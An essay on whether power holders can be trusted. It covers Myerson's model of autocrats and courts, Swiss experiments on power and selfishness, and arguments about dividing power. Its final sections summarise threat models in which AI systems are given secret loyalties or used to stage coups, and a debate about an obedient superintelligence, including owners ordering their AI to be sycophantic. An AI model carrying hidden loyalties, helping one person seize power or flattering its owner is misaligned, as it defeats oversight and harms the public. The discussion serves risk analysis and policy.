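If a ruler hides her opinion and pays her advisers for agreeing with one another instead of with her, they have a reason to study each other. Nyman and Cummins suggest that firms can reduce conformity by having employees with similar information compete for promotion. Competition between similarly informed advisers may help a ruler see who has worked hardest, but she learns less from each additional report. She can reduce the risk by asking each adviser how he knows what he claims, and by sending at least one of them to a part of the river the others haven't seen.

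## Whether the power holder can be trusted

A captain who fights for a claimant to the throne gets his reward only if she keeps her word after she wins. An adviser who tells the ruler unwelcome things relies on her promise not to punish him. Villagers who pay her grain tax depend on her too, though she has promised them nothing. All of them have to ask whether she would gain by breaking her word or mistreating them, and what kind of person she will be once she has power.

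### Why a ruler whom nobody can punish cannot make promises

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) argues that a ruler can gain by letting her supporters meet and act together if she will be tempted to cheat them once they have won her the throne. An example with two captains shows why.

Suppose the throne brings in 100 a year, and a challenger attacks every year. A claimant promises each of two captains 35 a year for as long as she rules. Fighting costs a captain 27 a year in danger and expense.

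| Captains she pays | Chance she survives each attack | Years she can expect to rule | Income she keeps each year | Value of her reign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 80% | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| One | 60% | 2.5 | 65 | 162.5 |
| None | 20% | 1.25 | 100 | 125 |

Once she is on the throne, she does best by paying one captain and cheating the other. If the captains never talk to each other, the one she still pays won't know he is fighting alone. Myerson calls a ruler absolute when she deals with each supporter separately, so that only the person she cheats can react.

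The captains can work this out before they join her. Each has an even chance of being the one she cheats, and the other would do better to take one payment and leave than to fight alone. Each therefore expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 35 = 14 from a first battle that costs him 27, so both stay at home.

She can still recruit one captain if she offers him 45 a year to make up for the greater risk of losing. Her reign is then worth 137.5 if she pays him and 125 if she doesn't, so he can believe she will pay. But before the battle for the throne, her prospects with one captain are worth only 82.5 (0.6 × 137.5). With two captains who trusted her, her prospects would be worth 120 (0.8 × 150), so she loses almost a third of that because she is free to cheat.

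Now suppose the captains meet at court, and both will refuse to fight for the ruler if she cheats either of them. Cheating would leave her with no captains and a reign worth 125 instead of 150, so she pays them both. Myerson calls this a weak court, because its members can desert the ruler at the next attack but can't remove her before it.

A weak court won't stop the ruler from robbing her captains if she is fairly safe without them. If she could survive 40 per cent of attacks alone, she could expect to rule for another 20 months and collect about 167, so she would rob both captains and rule without them. She would pay them only if they could depose her as soon as she missed a payment, because cheating them would then leave her with at most one year's income. Myerson calls a court with this power a strong court. Before the battle for the throne, she should want her captains to have this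 power, because otherwise they won't fight.

Myerson's own model allows any number of captains, and challengers arrive at random. In his numerical example, the ruler's income is 90. An absolute ruler can't recruit any captains if her rivals have more than about 12 each, and a ruler with a weak court can't recruit any if her rivals have more than about 16 each. Rulers with strong courts end up with 30 captains each and pay them 75 of the 90.

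A strong court protects only its members. Myerson points out that a ruler can cheat people whom the courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust. An adviser with a seat at court therefore has a reason to believe the ruler's promises, and a villager doesn't have that reason. The courtiers can extend the protection to outsiders by treating the ruler's breach of a law as seriously as the cheating of a courtier, and Myerson thinks formal constitutions get much of their force this way. But courtiers who share the spoils equally prefer a small court. In the example, an oligarchy of equals settles at 18 members instead of 30.

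Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their own courtiers and kept power. Myerson argues that an established tyrant can do this by spreading so much suspicion that nobody dares to coordinate against him. He regards such tyrannies as exceptions, because early supporters who foresaw the terror would not have helped the tyrant win. This reasoning doesn't protect an adviser who has already helped, and it depends on supporters being able to tell in advance which leaders will turn on them.

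Other political scientists doubt that bringing supporters together is enough. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) argues that institutions such as legislatures and parties can support power-sharing only if the ruler's allies could credibly rebel. In its model, the credibility of that threat depends more on the allies' political opportunities than on whether they expect one another to act. *Accessing the State* (Meng) argues that institutions restrain a ruler only when they strengthen possible challengers by giving other members of the elite access to the state. In the example, two captains who had handed their soldiers over to the ruler could still meet every week and share complaints, but she would have no reason to pay them.

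A ruler who means to keep her word can still find it hard to convince others that she will. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) describes this problem for elected leaders. Voters would like to give wide discretion to a leader who serves the public, but a leader with bad motives can make the same speeches and give equally plausible reasons for his policies. Voters who can't tell the two apart may refuse discretion to both.

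A ruler can show more clearly that she can be trusted by accepting a court that could depose her. In the example, a ruler who would have paid both captains anyway loses nothing by accepting, but one who planned to cheat loses 12.5. A refusal is harder to interpret, because an honest ruler might refuse too. Captains who can depose her can also demand more money, and if they insisted on 40 each, her reign would be worth 100 instead of 150.

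### Does power change the person who holds it?

Powerful people may behave badly because power makes them worse, because bad people are more likely to seek power, or because power lets people do what they would always have done if they could. Results from studies of who seeks public office have differed between countries. An experiment can rule out the second explanation by assigning power at random.

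In the first study of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) randomly chose 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland to be leaders. Each leader decided how to divide money with either one or three anonymous followers in the same room. A leader could keep the standard division, give up 10 points so that a follower gained 20, or gain 50 points by taking 60 from the followers. Some leaders could also gain 150 points by taking 180.

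The table gives the estimated share of leaders who took one of the selfish options.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders were given more or less power at random, so the more powerful ones could only have been more selfish to begin with by luck. But the experiment changed more than their power. The followers' total loss from the 50-point option was the same in both groups, so each follower lost 20 points when there were three of them, instead of 60 when there was one. Some leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. The fourth option also tripled what a leader could gain by being selfish.

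In the second study, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions in three stages. Beforehand, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent picked the selfish option. They told everyone this result. Then 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers in the second stage and the more lucrative selfish option in the third. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

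Of the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47 per cent of those with less power and 19 per cent of those with more power never took it in the last two stages. So most leaders in both groups broke their own standard at least once, but those with more power were more likely to do so.

The timing suggests that the more lucrative option increased leaders' selfishness more than the arrival of extra followers did. The estimated chance that a leader with growing power would be selfish in all five rounds of a stage was 20 per cent in the first stage. It rose to 25 per cent in the second, after the extra followers arrived, but this increase was small enough to be due to chance. It rose to 39 per cent in the third, when the more lucrative option became available.

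Bendahan and colleagues think that power makes it less painful to break a social norm. But the leaders' characters could also have stayed the same. A leader who would give up 80 points to avoid breaking the norm would refuse to break it for a gain of 50 points but would break it for a gain of 150.

If power only reveals character, a test with high enough stakes could expose a bad candidate before they become ruler, but if power changes character, a candidate could honestly pass every test and still become a bad ruler.

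Several weeks before the second study, the participants filled in a personality questionnaire. Those who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at first. The researchers had expected honesty to protect people from the effect of power, but growing power affected these participants as much as the others. Power had more than twice as much effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone.

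Other researchers have found that the effect of power depends on character. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and her co-authors, in which power made people act more selfishly if being moral was less important to their identity. They also cite 2001 work by Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh, which found a similar difference between people who expect a return for what they give and people who respond to others' needs.

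Mead et al. (2018) studied what psychological change might link power to corruption. They told each of 206 participants that they had achieved the best score on tests of leadership, but made only half of them the boss in a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards. The praise alone therefore could not explain a difference between the bosses and the rest. The researchers suspected that power would make people, especially those with high testosterone, feel more entitled and more willing to exploit others. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* states the conclusion in its title.

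Some related findings have not held up as well. Bendahan and colleagues also cite a 2012 paper in which Paul Piff and co-authors reported that people of higher social class behaved less ethically. In 2015, Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle published analyses of much larger surveys, in which people of higher class were, if anything, more generous and helpful. Researchers who study power have often cited the 2012 result, although class is not the same as power over others.

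In the experiments, leaders held power for about an hour over strangers they would never knowingly meet. They had no flatterers or enemies, and nobody could remove them. They also knew exactly how much their followers would lose from each choice, which a real ruler often doesn't. We can reasonably conclude that many ordinary people will take more from others when they can gain more by it and nobody can stop them. We can't infer from the experiments what twenty years in office does to a person.

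### What a well-meaning holder should do

According to one argument made in discussions of advanced AI, doing nothing is also a way of using power, so a ruler who leaves hers unused because this evidence makes that seem safest still has to defend her choice. If a person given unlimited power does nothing, everyone who is ill stays ill, although she could have cured them. The argument resembles an old one, usually credited to Epicurus, that a god who is able to prevent evil but does not want to must be malevolent.

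The argument has limits. A murderer is still responsible for a murder that the power holder could have prevented. And if the power holder has good reason to think she would do terrible harm by acting, doing nothing is right. But she needs that reason, and can't simply say that it isn't her place to decide, because if she leaves the decision to others, she has chosen who will make it.

Unlimited power also takes away the usual excuses. A weak ruler may say that she had to imprison her opponents or they would have killed her. If nothing could threaten her, she would have to admit that she imprisoned them because she wanted to. Real rulers and donors fall between these two cases, so they lose only some of these excuses. A donor who could pay for every vaccine a country needs can't say she lacks the money, but she can honestly say that she doesn't know which clinics would waste it.

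The case against keeping power starts from the holder's poor self-knowledge. In the second Swiss study, most leaders broke the standard they had endorsed. They had said what a responsible leader should do, not predicted what they would do themselves. Even so, a ruler can infer little about how she will rule from her sincere belief that selfish rule is wrong.

The power holder may also fail to notice if she gets worse. Advisers who depend on her have reason to repeat what she already thinks, so she may hear every year that she is as fair as ever. If she would want someone to stop her in that case, she has to arrange it in advance, because afterwards she won't agree that she has gotten worse.

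If a power holder gives up power, someone else will get it. The people who try to take it are unrepresentative of the population and may be worse than she is. Suppose she expects to do 50 units of good by staying, a typical citizen would do 60, and the general most likely to seize power if she left would do 10. She should hand power to the citizen if she can, and otherwise stay.

Keeping power because one's rivals would be worse is dangerous reasoning, since everyone who wants power can use it. Suppose ten people would all rule equally well, and each is as likely to overestimate his own ability as to underestimate it. The chance that at least one overestimates it is 99.9 per cent. That person concludes that he must take power before someone worse does. If several reach the same conclusion, they fight over it. A holder who keeps power only because she thinks her rivals are worse should therefore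 ask people with nothing to gain whether they agree.

She can also keep the power and let others take it from her under conditions she sets in advance. A donor could put her fortune in a foundation whose trustees can remove her, and a ruler could accept a strong court. This gives her some protection against her own decline while keeping someone in charge. But she then depends on the trustees or courtiers, who may have their own aims, and she has to choose them while her judgment is still good.

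### Whether more holders are better

She could instead divide the power among many people. One argument for doing so, from recent work on the long-run effects of AI, is that very good motives may be rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 both wants what is truly best and would spend nearly everything on it. With N holders chosen at random, the chance of including at least one such person is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

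This is about 1 per cent for 100 holders and 63 per cent for 10,000.

If 10,000 people each controlled an equal share of the resources and spent it separately, including one good person among them would achieve little, because she would direct only 0.01 per cent of the total. On average, the share spent on the best ends would be 0.01 per cent however many holders there were.

The argument therefore depends on the holders trading with each other. Suppose most of them want comfortable lives and some nearby land, and care little about distant places or the far future. A holder with the rare good motive can then gain control of most of what the others don't want by giving them very little in return.

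She may have rivals who care as much as she does about the same resources but want to use them for something incompatible. If they all have equal means, the resources are divided in proportion to their numbers. The third and fourth columns below give the average share that goes to the best ends. The last column adds the danger that one person in a million would destroy everything if given power, and that any one of them could do it alone.

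| Holders | Chance of at least one with the good motive | Share to the best ends, if rivals are equally common | The same, if rivals are ten times as common | Rivals equally common, and one person in a million a destroyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% | 9% | 43% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 50% | 9% | 45% |
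| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 50% | 9% | 18% |

In all these cases, 10,000 holders are far better than one. But adding holders stops helping once the group is likely to include people with the good motive, because new members bring rivals in the same proportion. If there are destroyers, a very large group is worse than a moderately large one.

Trade can also help when nobody has the rare motive. Suppose 10,000 holders each care mostly about their own project, but also care a thousandth as much about some common good, such as ending a disease. Nobody would pay for it alone, since each coin spent on it is worth only a thousandth of a coin to the giver. If they all agree to give one coin, each gives up 1 coin and gets a benefit worth 10 to them. The agreement has to be binding, because each would rather keep their coin and let the others pay.

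All these figures rest on guesses about how rare each kind of person is, which nobody has measured. They also depend on the holders being as different from one another as people chosen at random. A hundred officers who seize power together have probably served in the same army and admired the same general, so they may add little more variety than two or three strangers would. The calculation also leaves out wars between holders, except those a destroyer might cause. A ruler who wants the benefits described here has to include people unlike herself and give them a way to make lasting agreements.

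### Whether one person with obedient AI would rule well

The two captains could trust their ruler because she needed them. Suppose she replaces them with machines that cost nothing and defeat 95 per cent of challengers. She can then expect to rule for 20 years and keep the whole income of 100 a year, a total of 2,000. No promise of loyalty from the captains is worth that much to her, and she has no reason to accept a court that could depose her.

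Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* treats the use of AI to seize power as a serious risk, even in established democracies. It argues that leaders could make a workforce of advanced AI systems loyal to them alone, or give systems secret loyalties that others would find hard to detect. A few people might also gain exclusive access to the systems most useful for seizing power, such as those that plan strategy or attack computer networks. The paper considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects most likely to stage such a coup.

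In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it disagree about how bad it would be if one person gained that much control. They exchanged drafts for about ten rounds, each revising his statement to answer the other's. Both consider a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that does what its owner tells it.

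Herd argues that most people in this position would rule well. He thinks that nearly everyone has more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that past rulers did their worst when they were afraid, misinformed or competing for wealth. A ruler who might lose her throne and be tortured to death has reasons for cruelty that a perfectly secure one would not have. A secure ruler also wouldn't need to take anything from her subjects, since machines would produce all she wanted. If the economy grew a thousandfold and she spent 1 per cent of it on other people, they would share ten times as much as the whole world produces today.

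The other part of Herd's case is that the ruler would have a truthful adviser. Rulers have often caused disasters because their subordinates lied to them. In 1959, the party chief of Ryazan, in the Soviet Union, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries in a year. Officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, and production collapsed. A ruler with a truthful and very capable AI adviser could have foreseen this. Herd expects that such advice, together with security and a great deal of time to think, would improve most people. Herd therefore says that power "purifies" and attributes corruption to the competition for power.

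He thinks spreading such systems widely would be more dangerous. If millions of people could each tell an AI to invent weapons or build a better AI, a single vicious person might cause a catastrophe. Safety would then require a good defence against every possible weapon, or surveillance so complete that whoever ran it would hold all the power anyway. This is the danger in the last column of the table above, but with far more destroyers able to act.

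According to cousin_it, the size of the power gap matters more than the ruler's character. The same man, Leopold II, was a good king to the Belgians and a horrible one to the Congolese. He needed Congolese labour, whereas a ruler with machines would not need anyone's. That may not make her subjects safe, because, as cousin_it points out, the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and this did not protect them. A ruler with resources to spare could also spend them on new creatures she liked better than her subjects.

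cousin_it also doubts that the ruler would want a truthful adviser. Rulers have always liked yes-men, and she could order her AI to be one. Her view of herself would then drift further from reality each year, with nobody able to correct it. If several such rulers competed, the winners would probably be those who spent least on ordinary people. As for the danger from individuals, he argues that defences improve along with weapons. A virus that one person designs in a basement may meet a cure that someone else's AI designs in another.

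One reader of the debate imagined a three-year-old ruler who got everything he asked for and never faced a difficulty unless he requested it. The child would be perfectly secure and have the best adviser in the world, but he would be unlikely to grow up wise. An adult might likewise prefer endless entertainment to examining his own values. Another reader objected that many people today are already physically safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd accepted that the desire for status would remain, but thought it would often lead a ruler to seek approval by treating people well.

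A commenter on Herd's longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), compared its reasoning to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that someone who hurts others whenever he benefits from it is a bad person, and that removing the benefit doesn't make him good. Herd replied that his argument doesn't require the ruler to be good, because a little more empathy than sadism is enough once she can be kind while giving up almost nothing.

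The Swiss experiments are relevant to this exchange but can't settle it. The leaders were secure and fully informed, as Herd's ruler would be, yet many were selfish. But every selfish choice earned them money, which they presumably wanted. Herd's prediction is about people who already have everything money can buy, and no experiment has studied such people.

His argument about truthful advice is weaker. An owner can tell an obedient system to stop being honest with her, and Herd himself writes that powerful people will tell their AI to be sycophantic because they dislike difficult questions. Obedience also requires judgment. If the owner gives a reckless order while drunk, the system has to decide whether to follow it or do what she would want when sober. By making thousands of such choices for her, it will gain real authority, as a minister does by drafting decrees.

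Herd is cautious about his own conclusion. He gives the people most likely to gain control a 1 to 10 per cent chance of being truly horrible rulers, and agrees that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. He also thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, since its members could keep the worst of them from having full control. Both he and cousin_it would prefer that nobody build such systems for now, or that developers build ones that follow human morality instead of one owner's orders. They disagree about which danger to accept if neither happens.

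Forethought recommends that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would prevent any one company from secretly controlling every system that guards a government. These rules would need to be in force before anyone had a workforce loyal only to them, because afterwards nobody could make that person accept the rules.
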